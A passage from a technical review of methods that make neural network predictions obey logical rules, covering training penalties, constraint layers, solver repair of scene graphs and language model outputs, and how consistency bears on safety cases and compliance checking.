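Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. RCGRU showed the same pattern at the stricter overlap of 0.75, where the penalty alone raised f-mAP from 15.98 to 17.26, repair alone raised it to 16.03, and both together raised it to 17.27. Yet Giunchiglia and colleagues found that the penalties never significantly reduced the number of inconsistent predictions. Repair made all the predictions consistent and barely changed accuracy.

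The small effect of repair is partly due to the measure. When the solver changed a label, the researchers moved its score to 0.001 above or below the threshold, so a false label with a score of 0.6 dropped to 0.499 and still ranked above many other boxes. The repair method also mattered, since changing as few labels as possible lowered f-mAP for all six networks, while the other two methods never lowered it.

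The Łukasiewicz formula may help explain why its penalty left so many violations. If each of the ten agents has a score of 0.1, the scores add up to 1, so the rule that every box must have an agent counts as completely true and the penalty is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the box has no agent because every score is too low.

The one-point gain is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried three weights for each penalty and nine thresholds for each repair method, and reported the best. For RCGRU at overlap 0.5, the other two versions of the penalty lowered f-mAP, to 30.67 and 29.57.

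Stoian and colleagues later trained an RCGRU network with different amounts of labelled video from the same dataset. These are the f-mAP scores at overlap 0.5:

| Labelled data used | No rules | Gödel penalty | Łukasiewicz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 |

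The penalties helped most when there was little labelled data, which fits the analysis by Wang and colleagues. The product penalty changed the score by less than half a point in every case. Small differences mean little here, because the network without rules scored slightly lower with all the data than with three quarters of it.

Unlabelled video also helped, as long as the penalty was off at the start of training. With 10% of the data labelled and another 10% unlabelled, the network trained this way with the product penalty scored 27.24, while the network trained without rules on only the labelled data scored 24.49.

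### A penalty that lowered recall

In a November 2026 experiment, a penalty removed most contradictions but made the predictions less accurate. Zeno and colleagues built CoupledSGA, a network that forecasts the relations in future video frames and lets relations that share an object influence one another. They compared it with SceneSayerODE, which forecasts each relation separately.

| Model | Recall@20 | Contradiction rate |
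|---|---|---|
| SceneSayerODE | 44.15% | 54.40% |
| CoupledSGA without the penalty | 42.21% | 45.92% |
| CoupledSGA with the penalty | 35.18% | 4.07% |

The penalty for two labels that exclude each other is the product of their scores. Suppose the network gives "sitting on" a score of a = 0.8 and "standing on" a score of b = 0.2, so the product ab is 0.16. The network calculates each score from a raw value with a sigmoid function, whose slope is a(1 − a) for the first label and b(1 − b) for the second. The slope of the penalty with respect to each raw value is therefore:

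- for "sitting on": b × a(1 − a) = 0.032
- for "standing on": a × b(1 − b) = 0.128

Each training step lowers the raw values in proportion to these slopes, so it pushes "standing on" down four times as hard as "sitting on". The gap between the two raw values grows in proportion to

ab(1 − b) − ab(1 − a) = ab(a − b)

This is positive whenever a is larger than b, so the penalty always strengthens the label that is already ahead. The true label does not appear in the formula. If the person is standing, the penalty reinforces the mistake, and only the ordinary part of the loss counteracts it.

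The fuzzy penalties behave similarly. For two labels that exclude each other, the product version is the same formula, ab. The Gödel version pushes down only the lower score, and the Łukasiewicz version pushes the lower score down faster than the higher one. This may be why Stoian and colleagues got better results by delaying the penalty, since by then the network's leading label is right more often.

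The penalty also puts labels that appear in several rules at a disadvantage. "Not contacting" appears in three rules because it excludes "holding", "touching" and "carrying", which each appear in only one. If all the scores are equal, the penalty pushes "not contacting" down three times as hard as each of the others, whether or not it is correct.

The recall figures show only the penalty's harm. As the first section explained, this kind of recall counts only the top predicate in each group, and all seven of Zeno and colleagues' exclusion rules concern two predicates from the same group. Removing a contradiction therefore cannot raise recall, but recall can fall if the penalty puts a wrong predicate on top or moves a correct triple down the ranking.

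Repairing the finished scores would probably have reduced recall less than training with the rules did. Four of the seven rules concern predicates that appear in no other rule. For these, a solver would remove the lower-scoring predicate and keep the top one, which would leave this kind of recall unchanged. Zeno and colleagues did not test repair.

Their experiment was also small, with 800 videos and only four epochs (passes over the training data), and the penalty was active in the last two. The figures are averages over three training runs. The researchers expect the penalty to do less harm once the network ranks most labels correctly, and two epochs may not have been enough for that.

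### Rules as a layer of the network

A constraint layer adjusts the output during training too, so the network can learn to make predictions that are good after the adjustment. DisjunctiveNet (Pal and Li, May 2026) is designed for rules with alternatives, such as "if the input has this property, the output must lie in one of these ranges". Its last layer replaces the network's output with the nearest values that satisfy every rule that applies to the input.

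Suppose the rules allow values from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, and the network's output is 4.5. The nearest allowed value is 3, at a distance of 1.5. Pal and Li want to find the nearest allowed value with a linear program, an optimisation problem without whole-number variables, because that kind is easier to include in training. But a linear program cannot represent a range with a gap in it. Filling in the gap makes the range 0 to 10, which wrongly allows 4.5.

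They solve this by recording the distance from the network's output as a second coordinate before filling the gap. The value 3 becomes the point (3, 1.5), and the value 7 becomes (7, 2.5). Filling the gap now adds the points between these two, which all have distances above 1.5. At 4.5, for example, the smallest distance is 1.875. The point with the smallest distance is still (3, 1.5), so the program returns 3, which the rules allow.

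Pal and Li prove that the output satisfies every applicable rule exactly, provided a solution exists and the solver returns a corner of the solution space, as common methods do. If the rules contradict each other for some input, the layer passes the network's output through unchanged.

They tested the layer on a simulated cooling system and on real data about gene activity in blood cells. Under a typical rule for the cells, if certain genes are active enough, at least one of the matching cell types must receive a high probability. The layer satisfied the rules for every cell whose rules were compatible, while networks trained with penalties often broke them. It also improved cell classification when there were few training examples. With more examples, the network without rules was the most accurate, though it broke the rules more often.

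In the cooling task, the layer took 28.62 milliseconds per prediction, compared with less than a microsecond for the network alone. The full guarantee requires the layer to consider every combination of alternatives. Ten rules with two alternatives each can produce 1,024 combinations. A version that needs less computation handles each rule separately, but its output can break the rules.

Other layers avoid some of this work by supporting fewer kinds of rule or offering a weaker guarantee. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) combines an accurate network with a "safe" one whose output always satisfies the constraints. If the limit is 10, the accurate network's output is 12 and the safe network's is 6, the layer adds two thirds of the first to one third of the second, which gives exactly 10. This needs no solver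 when the network is in use. But it works only for linear constraints, where any mixture of two allowed answers is also allowed. A rule like "left or right" is excluded because halfway between the two is not an allowed answer.

Many layers instead correct the output in small steps. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) reduced the computation in each step by ignoring constraints that are in no danger of being broken. For a power grid model with 372 limits on the flow through its lines, the layer considered an average of only 21.5 limits per step. The time per prediction fell from 34.4 to 6.1 milliseconds, partly because the faster version also took fewer steps. Under certain conditions the violations shrink towards zero, but they may not reach it.

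How easily someone can change a rule depends on the layer. DisjunctiveNet sets up a new linear program for each input, so a developer could add a rule without retraining, and the guarantee would cover it. However, the network would not have learned to work with the new rule, so the layer would only be repairing its output. The method of Constante Flores and colleagues requires optimising the safe network again when a constraint is added.

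### Comparisons across tasks

Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues compared the sampling and primal-dual penalties with ILP repair on nine tasks, including image classification, question answering and extracting relations from text. Repair alone was the most accurate method on most tasks, and it left no violations on any of them. The penalties reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. In a task about facts such as "is a bird" and "can fly", the sampling penalty cut the violation rate from 0.22% to 0.01%.

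In two tasks, including entity and relation extraction, a simple network with repair did better than a stronger network without rules. With little training data, rules that supplied outside knowledge, such as which entities can stand in a relation, were especially useful. Rules that linked the answers to different questions helped less, because a small dataset contains fewer linked questions.

Penalties did better than repair when the base model's probabilities were very inaccurate. In one task, a network had to learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The rule that the digits must add up to that sum had to be part of training, because it took the place of the missing labels. Without it, the network could not learn what each image showed, and a solver could not recover the digits from the network's meaningless probabilities. As described earlier,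 though, a network trained this way may learn a wrong reading that satisfies the rule equally well.

In Buleshnyi and colleagues' artificial tasks, exact repair also outperformed constraint layers that correct the output by approximate methods. But the most accurate model for true/false values was not given the rules. It predicts the values one after another, so each prediction can take the earlier ones into account, and it learned the rules from the training data well enough that it almost never broke them. A solver could still repair its few inconsistent predictions.

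## Can the same method repair the output of language models?

A solver can repair a language model's output, but it first needs a probability for every part of that output. Like the vision-language models that write scene graphs as text, a language model gives no score to the relations it leaves out. Open models do provide the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) they write, but this is the probability that the token comes next, given the text so far. That probability can be low just because the same relation can be worded in several ways.

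### Yes-or-no answers

Early work avoided this difficulty by asking yes-or-no questions, where the model's confidence in its answer can serve as the probability. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants. They also collected 2,612 soft rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". Overriding one of Macaw's answers incurred a penalty based on Macaw's confidence in that answer, and breaking a rule incurred the rule's own penalty. A weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

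Macaw answered "yes" far too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. It also accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which violates a rule. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because Macaw had also accepted that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules. Over the whole test, the solver raised the F1 score from 69.3% to 85.8% and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%.

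The solver also made new mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer. Several weak rules implied that something that has a tail and catches mice is a cat, and together they outweighed a much stronger rule against it.

Collecting rules by hand is slow, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network to infer them. The paper's system, ConCoRD, turns each question and answer into a statement, and the second network estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. If it assigns a 95% probability to a contradiction between two answers, choosing both multiplies the score of that combination by 0.05. In one of the paper's examples, the language model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia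 and Afghanistan. The inferred contradiction makes the solver change the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

On questions from BeliefBank, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 83.1% to 91.4%. The hand-collected rules raised it only to 86.2%, perhaps because ConCoRD ignores inferred rules when the second network is unsure of them.

But some of the inferred rules are wrong, and the solver enforces them like any others. With a larger version of Macaw, ConCoRD changed 1,000 answers and made 277 of them worse. In tests with questions about images, some errors occurred because the program garbled a statement, and the second network then failed to detect the relation that would have corrected the answer. In other cases, the rule was sound, but the base model was so confident in a wrong answer that the solver changed a correct one to match it.

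The same weakness appears when a language model writes the rules itself. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) tested this on problems such as scheduling. The solver's answer is the best one only under the rules the model wrote, and weaker models wrote them less reliably.

Another approach uses a solver to find contradictions but leaves the correction to the language model. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) showed the model which of its answers conflicted and asked it to revise them. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with compatible answers rose from 56% to 94%. Its accuracy on single questions was 85%, about the same as when it only reasoned step by step (84%).

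### Counting what the model writes

For longer outputs, a program can estimate the probabilities by sampling. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers. If a relation appears in seven out of ten answers, its estimated probability is 0.7.

For a question with a short answer, such as a number, sampling several answers and choosing the most common one often helps. This technique is called self-consistency, although it does not check any rules. It does not work well for whole graphs, because hardly any two samples are the same and few are completely right. But each correct relation still appears in most samples, so it makes more sense to count how often each relation appears.

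Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, used this idea to work out the order of events in news articles. Their datasets included OmniTemp and MATRES. They asked GPT-4o five times to label every pair of events as "before", "after", "equal" or "vague", then used an ILP to find the most probable labels that obey rules such as "if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C". They also tested voting without rules, so their results show how much each step contributed.

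| | F1 on OmniTemp | F1 on MATRES | Contradictions per OmniTemp document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 68.5 | 58.4 | 7 |
| Most common label from five answers | 72.4 | 58.0 | 9 |
| Most probable labels that obey the rules | 74.5 | 63.0 | 0 |

Sampling helped more than the rules did on OmniTemp, though that test contained only ten documents, and only the rules helped on MATRES. Solving the optimisation problem added about four seconds to the nearly six minutes that GPT-4o needed for each document. When the researchers applied the same rules to a network trained on labelled examples, its F1 score rose on three datasets but fell from 80.6 to 79.2 on MATRES.

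### Merging whole graphs

The events in those articles were already marked, so it was clear which labels belonged together. A model that draws a flowchart from a description also has to name the steps, and it may write "reorder item" in one sample and "order more stock" in the next.

AbsCon, a system from August 2025, merges such samples before solving. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The paper's lead author also led the scene graph experiments.

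1. The language model writes ten graphs in response to the same prompt, which includes the rules. The program discards any that it cannot read as a graph.
2. The program matches the graphs by comparing the meanings of their labels and looking for the cheapest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one graph into another. This helps it recognise a step by its place in the graph as well as its name.
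3. It counts how often each node and arrow appears and divides by the number of graphs.
4. A solver chooses the most probable combination of nodes and arrows that obeys the rules.

The last step maximises the same sum of logarithms used for scene graphs, again treating the parts as independent. An extra rule removes an arrow if the solver removes the node at either end.

Suppose a text says that a clerk receives an order and checks the stock, then ships the item if it is available and reorders it if not. The rules require a single starting point, at least two arrows out of every decision, and a path from the start to every other step. The model's three samples all include the four real steps and the arrows "receive → check stock" and "check stock → ship", but differ in the following parts.

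| Part | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step "call customer" | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Check stock → reorder | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |
| Receive → reorder | No | Yes | No | 0.33 |
| Ship → reorder | No | No | Yes | 0.33 |
| Call customer → check stock | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |
| Call customer → ship | No | Yes | No | 0.33 |

All three samples break a rule. Samples 1 and 2 have two starting points, because nothing leads to the invented step "call customer". In samples 2 and 3, the stock check has only one arrow leading out.

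Keeping every part with a probability above 0.5 would also fail. It would include "call customer" and exclude all five disputed arrows, so "call customer" and "reorder" would both be extra starting points, and the stock check would still have only one outgoing arrow.

The stock check must have a second outgoing arrow, and the only one available leads to "reorder". Adding it divides the probability by 0.67 ÷ 0.33 = 2 and connects "reorder" to the rest of the chart. No sample contains an arrow into "call customer" or "receive", so the solver must remove one of them. "Receive" appears in every sample, so the solver removes "call customer", which divides the probability by 2 again. The result is the correct flowchart, although none of the samples was correct.

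Parts that appear in every sample have an estimated probability of 1, so the formula assigns an infinite penalty to removing them. Three or even ten samples do not justify such certainty, and a program can avoid the problem by capping the estimates slightly below 1. Conversely, if the model writes a correct relation only 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it will be missing from all ten samples, in which case the solver cannot add it.

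### Results on three tasks

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested AbsCon on three tasks:

- Flowcharts: the model turned descriptions of procedures into charts, under rules like those in the example.
- Taxonomies: the model arranged a given list of terms into a hierarchy. There must be one root, every other term must have exactly one parent, and there can be no loops.
- Programs: the model translated questions about CLEVR scenes into chains of operations, such as "select the cubes, then report the colour". A program that breaks a rule usually cannot run.

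They used four models released in 2024. The scores below compare a single answer with AbsCon's result from ten.

| Model | Flowcharts, F1 | Taxonomies, F1 | Programs, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.19 → 76.59 | 59.20 → 73.83 | 39.00% → 69.67% |
| GPT-4o | 79.13 → 79.73 | 69.69 → 75.93 | 65.33% → 81.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.98 → 77.79 | 59.84 → 68.81 | 38.00% → 74.67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.54 → 79.85 | 71.14 → 75.94 | 65.00% → 89.67% |

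AbsCon improved all twelve scores, but the flowchart scores rose by only 0.78 points on average. The smaller models improved more than the larger ones from the same family. In three of six comparisons, a small model with AbsCon scored higher than a single answer from the larger model in its family, although the small model had to generate ten answers.

### Where the gains came from

Several samples contain more information than one, even without any rules. Chen, Wei and colleagues also tried running all ten programs and choosing the most common answer, with and without those that failed to run.

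| Model | One program | Vote among all ten | Vote among those that ran | AbsCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.00% | 33.67% | 65.33% | 69.67% |
| GPT-4o | 65.33% | 66.00% | 80.33% | 81.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.00% | 28.67% | 73.00% | 74.67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.00% | 70.00% | 88.33% | 89.67% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, discarding the failed programs and voting among the rest accounted for 35 of the 36.67 points gained. This uses the rules only as a filter and needs no solver. Merging the parts added 1 to 4.3 points, depending on the model.

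The solver was much better at producing programs that ran than at producing correct ones. For 19.67% of the 300 questions, none of GPT-4o-mini's ten programs ran. AbsCon reduced that share to 1.67% by assembling working programs for about 54 more questions, but the number of correct answers rose by only 13. Some of those may have been correct by chance, since a third of the questions had yes-or-no answers.

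No equivalent test separates the effect of sampling from that of the rules for taxonomies, but the results for Llama 3.1 70B give some indication. Its single answers already obeyed the rules 95% of the time. Fixing the other 5% could have raised the average F1 score by 5 points at most, and only if those graphs went from entirely wrong to perfect. The actual gain was 4.80 points, so most of it must have come from combining samples. On both taxonomies and flowcharts, AbsCon's graphs also scored higher on average than the samples that were consistent from the start.

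### Why voting on the parts did harm

Combining samples without the rules made most results worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested a simple vote that kept every relation found in most samples. On taxonomies, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score from 59.84 to 44.55. Precision rose from 67.24% to 82.23%, but recall fell from 55.55% to 33.16%.

The vote removes a correct relation whenever the samples disagree too much. Suppose four of the ten samples place "penguin" under "seabird", three under "bird" and three under "animal". None of these relations appears in more than half of the samples, so the vote leaves "penguin" without a parent. The rules require one, so the solver picks "seabird" unless that conflicts with something else. Eirew and colleagues did not have this problem because their vote chose the most common of four labels for each pair, so it never left a pair blank.

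Missing parts were an even bigger problem for programs. For Llama 3.1 8B, 86.33% of the programs assembled by voting ran, but only 19% gave the right answer. Many programs probably lacked a step and so computed the answer to a different question.

### Why some graphs remained inconsistent

AbsCon made every graph consistent in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. In the other six, between 96.63% and 99.08% of the graphs were consistent. Chen, Wei and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes failed to produce the parts needed for a consistent graph.

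The solver can easily fail to find a solution for a taxonomy. If no sample gives a parent to either "penguin" or "oak", both have to be roots, but the rules allow only one. More samples or a better model might provide the missing relation.

The explanation is less convincing for flowcharts, where all four models fell short of 100%. A chart reduced to a single step satisfies all five rules listed for this task, so the solver should always have at least one option, though a poor one. Some other part of the process may have failed, such as translating the rules for the solver.

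### Why more samples can hurt

Most of the improvement came from the first five to eight samples. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly less accurate on taxonomies and programs with more than about five samples. Chen, Wei and colleagues suspect that small models tend to repeat the same mistakes, which then dominate the counts.

Counting measures how often a model writes something, and extra samples only make that measurement more precise. Suppose a model chooses between two parents for a term and picks the right one 40% of the time. A majority of five samples is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 25%. Where the model is usually right, more samples make the majority more accurate. The overall effect depends on the balance between choices the model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

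Even with ten samples, AbsCon's merged graph usually scored lower than the best single sample, so there is room for improvement. However, identifying the best sample would require knowing the true graph.

### Enforcing the rules while the model writes

AbsCon starts only when the samples are complete. By then, the model may have made an early mistake and written the rest of the graph to fit it. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) presents MeMoDecode, a system that checks the rules while the model writes.

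MeMoDecode blocks any token that would break the grammar of the output format. Each time the model finishes a node or an arrow, a solver also checks whether the unfinished graph can still become consistent. If a taxonomy gives "penguin" two parents, for example, no addition can fix it, so the program deletes the output back to the most recent point from which a consistent graph was possible and lets the model try again. A term without a parent passes this check because the model may still add one.

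The researchers tested six open models on four tasks. Three resembled those used for AbsCon, and the fourth involved questions about coloured blocks. On average, the consistency rate was 23 percentage points higher than with no restrictions and 8 points higher than with the grammar alone. About a third of the 23-point gain came from two models that had almost never written flowcharts in the right format.

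The method does not guarantee consistency. After 50 failed attempts, it stops checking the rules and enforces only the grammar. The model can also finish too early, leaving a problem that further text could have fixed. With the method, Llama 3.3 70B wrote consistent programs for CLEVR questions 77.0% of the time, compared with 58.2% under the grammar alone.

The share of correct answers to those questions also rose, from 52.0% to 65.7%, mainly because a program has to run to give any answer. For taxonomies and flowcharts, the F1 score changed by at most 0.4 points. With Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, the share of consistent taxonomies rose from 82.0% to 91.3%, but the F1 score rose only from 60.2 to 60.4. This again suggests that AbsCon's improvement on taxonomies came largely from combining samples, since MeMoDecode generates only one graph.

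Chen, Babikian and Hernández López prove that their method, MeMoDecode, never does worse than the grammar alone, provided that inconsistent outputs score zero and the solver rejects only pieces that make a consistent graph impossible. This is because, as with scene accuracy, an output that obeys the rules passes through unchanged. In 20,250 comparisons, MeMoDecode did better 715 times and worse once, when a very large number in the model's output caused a software error.

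The extra time goes mostly into rewriting. For CLEVR programs, the smallest model took about seven times as long as with the grammar alone, while Llama 3.3 70B took less than twice as long. That is still faster than writing ten complete answers. However, MeMoDecode has to control the choice of every token, which the companies behind most commercial models do not allow, whereas AbsCon needs only the finished text.

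MeMoDecode also differs in that it never compares whole graphs. If the model starts by placing "whale" under "fish", and a consistent taxonomy is still possible, that relation stays and the rest of the taxonomy has to be consistent with it. A solver with several complete samples can still reject the relation.

With diffusion language models, a solver can search for the best complete answer while the text is being written. These models fill in blanks over several steps, in any order, and provide the probabilities the solver needs for every option in each blank. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that uses this. At each step, it finds a complete answer that obeys the rules, keeps the parts with the highest confidence, and lets the model update its probabilities for the rest. All the outputs in the paper's nine tasks obeyed the rules. For one model, the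 share of travel plans that matched the reference rose from 19.9% to 92.1%.

In one task, an arithmetic puzzle, the rules covered the form of the answer but not the calculation. The three models solved between 0.8% and 1.4% of these puzzles, whereas guessing among the permitted answers would solve 1.0%.

Stronger models leave less for the rules to correct in some tasks. Without restrictions and with its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.5 wrote consistent taxonomies 98.7% of the time and consistent flowcharts every time. Its F1 scores were only 71.8 and 78.4, so the rules could detect almost none of its remaining errors. On CLEVR questions, however, 82.9% of its programs were consistent and 82.2% gave the right answer, so nearly all the wrong answers came from programs that a solver could have identified as inconsistent.

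## What does consistency buy the systems that use the predictions, and does it resist attack?

A program that uses repaired graphs can rely on every stated rule, so it needs no code for situations the rules exclude, and it gets consistent answers to questions the rules connect. The rules can also expose some attacks on the base model, but they protect much less against an attacker who alters several predictions together.

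### Input without impossible cases

Suppose a robot has to list the objects on a table from left to right. A simple program finds an object with nothing to its left, adds it to the list, removes it from the graph and repeats. If the raw graph has A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, every object has something to its left, so the program stops with an error or searches forever.

A solver prevents this if its rules forbid any object from being left of itself and require "A left of C" whenever "A left of B" and "B left of C" hold. Any loop, however long, would then put some object to the left of itself. But in their study of photographs, Chen and colleagues forbade only loops of two or three objects, so a loop of four could still have reached the program. The program must also handle the case where the solver returns no graph, but that is one exception instead of many.

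### Matching answers to related queries

A program can answer "Is anything left of the cube?" by searching the graph for left(x, cube), and the inverse question, "Is the cube right of anything?", by searching for right(cube, x). The two answers should always match.

Suppose a ball is to the left of the cube. The base model gives left(ball, cube) a probability of 0.8 and gives every relation not in the table a probability near zero.

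| Probability of right(cube, ball) | Graph | Anything left of the cube? | Cube right of anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Raw | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | Repaired | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | Raw | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | Repaired | No | No |

In the last row, the two probabilities add up to less than 1, so the solver rejects both relations. The answers then match, but both are wrong.

This can remove an accidental safeguard. Suppose a robot arm's planner uses the inverse query to find a free side of the cube, and a separate collision checker uses the direct one. With the raw graph, the planner sends the arm to the left side, but the collision checker detects the ball there and stops it. Neither program detects the ball if both use the repaired graph in the last row. Two programs that read the same repaired graph are not independent checks on each other.

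Chen and colleagues point out that a completely correct graph answers every query correctly. Consistency alone guarantees only that the graph's answers do not contradict each other in ways the rules forbid.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Chen and colleagues argue that experts can write many safety requirements as rules for scene graphs. They consider the neglect of such rules a major obstacle to certifying scene graph networks.

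Repair can support a claim such as "every graph that the planner receives assigns each car exactly one lane", so an engineer can design and test the planner on that assumption. The assigned lanes may still be wrong, and any claim that they are correct requires error rates measured on images like those the system will encounter.

The evidence for the claim about lanes in the graph can be very strong, because a short, separate program can test every grounded rule on every finished graph without relying on the solver to be free of bugs. Someone still has to show that the formal rule means what the engineer intended.

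But such a claim alone is weak evidence of safety, because even the repaired graphs from the failed CLEVR model would have passed this test. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their experiments support using the method in self-driving cars.

### What the automotive standard asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the current international guidance on AI safety in road vehicles. It addresses the risk that inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI component make the vehicle behave unsafely. According to ISO, it describes properties that developers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing specific methods.

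Repair could contribute to such an argument but could not replace the rest of it, because a consistent graph can still leave out a pedestrian. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable requirements for the AI component, such as error rates, but argues that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Even if such requirements existed, a consistency rate of 100% would not be enough to meet a limit on wrong graphs.

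More specific requirements may follow. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a September news report, describes a new international standard that Chinese and American experts are leading. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says in the report that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 hours of operation, and that engineers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

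A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 1.08 billion frames in 10,000 hours. The best repaired model on Blocksworld got 1.15% of scenes wrong, which at that speed would mean a wrong graph about every three seconds. This rate is not directly comparable to a failure rate, because most wrong graphs would not cause a failure. To relate the two, an engineer would have to know which errors in a graph are dangerous, but scene accuracy counts all errors equally.

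### Scene graphs as input to a rule checker

Some programs use scene graphs to decide whether a situation breaks a safety rule. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, September 2026) presents one called GUARDEN. A language model breaks a written rule into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each statement either gives an object a property or relates two objects. For each image, GUARDEN then builds a scene graph of the objects that these statements mention. It detects objects, text and depth with separate tools, and works out the relations with fixed geometric rules. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict.

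This makes it easy to change a rule. Before 2022, a British gambling advertisement broke the advertising code if it appealed more to children than to adults. The revised code forbids any strong appeal to children, regardless of the appeal to adults, with an exception for advertisers who take steps to limit the risk. GUARDEN represents the new rule as:

(character appeals strongly ∨ text appeals strongly ∨ whole advertisement appeals strongly) ∧ ¬steps taken

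GUARDEN approved an online casino's advertisement with a cartoon mascot under the old rule and, without retraining, rejected it under the new one. Both verdicts matched the regulator's.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARDEN on 24,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe cases, using American food and building codes, Meta's content rules and the British advertising code. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Area | Model given the rule as text | Best alternative method | GUARDEN |
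|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 45.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Construction safety | 78.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Social media content | 26.6 | 59.5 | 69.0 |
| Advertising | 57.1 | 57.4 | 74.9 |

GUARDEN averaged 78.7, 9.8 points above the best alternative's average. Its gain on food safety is smaller than the variation between its runs. On social media images, cues such as blood or protest scenes led the model given the rule text to report false violations in 15.5% of cases, compared with 3.2% for GUARDEN. Removing the step that identifies relations lowered GUARDEN's F1 score by 30.1%, more than removing any other component.

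GUARDEN does not repair its graphs, so their errors carry over into the verdicts. Kim and colleagues warn that missed objects become "silent gaps". Under a rule that everyone on a scaffold must wear a helmet, the program reports a false violation if the detector misses a helmet, and it can overlook a real violation if the detector misses a worker.

### Checking before repairing

Repairing the graph first could make such a checker useless. Suppose a worker is standing on a scaffold without a helmet. The base model gives "on scaffold" a probability of 0.9 and "wearing helmet" 0.2, so a check of the raw graph reports a violation.

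If a solver enforces the helmet rule before the check, it can add a helmet to the graph, which divides the graph's probability by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, or take the worker off the scaffold, which divides it by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The solver adds the helmet, the smaller reduction, and the site passes the check. The checker can never detect a breach of a rule that the solver has already enforced, just as the hard lane rule removed the wrong-way driver.

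The solver should therefore enforce only rules that hold in every possible scene, such as the inverse rules, and leave safety rules to the checker. Repairs based on these rules can help, for example when a safety rule uses "above" and the raw graph contains only the matching "below". But they can also delete a true relation, as they did with the ball and the cube. It is safest to check both the raw and the repaired graph and to review any image for which the results differ.

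*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026), a test of text-to-image generators, shows why it can be important to leave graphs unrepaired. It extracts a scene graph from each generated image, and a solver checks whether the graph obeys the rules in the prompt. Compared with human verdicts on 3,887 images, the results had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.98. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best generator satisfied 98% of rules about single objects but only 53% of complex conditional rules about several objects. If the solver had repaired the graphs to fit the prompts, every generator would have appeared perfect on satisfiable prompts.

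Records of violations are also useful for a safety case, but a log of repaired graphs would not contain them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements partly from weaknesses discovered during operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that compares an AI component's behaviour with formal specifications and keeps a log for auditors.

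### Detecting objects that do not fit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in a way people barely notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. The rest of the image may still show a junction with a pedestrian crossing, where a speed limit sign would be unusual. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used such mismatches to detect attacks.

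Li and colleagues' system learns what normally surrounds each kind of object instead of using written rules. It describes each region of an image by its visual features and by how the other regions and the whole scene influence them. For each class of object, they trained an autoencoder on descriptions of unaltered objects. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If the detector labels a region "speed limit sign", the autoencoder for speed limit signs tries to reconstruct the region's description. A poor reconstruction suggests that the label is wrong.

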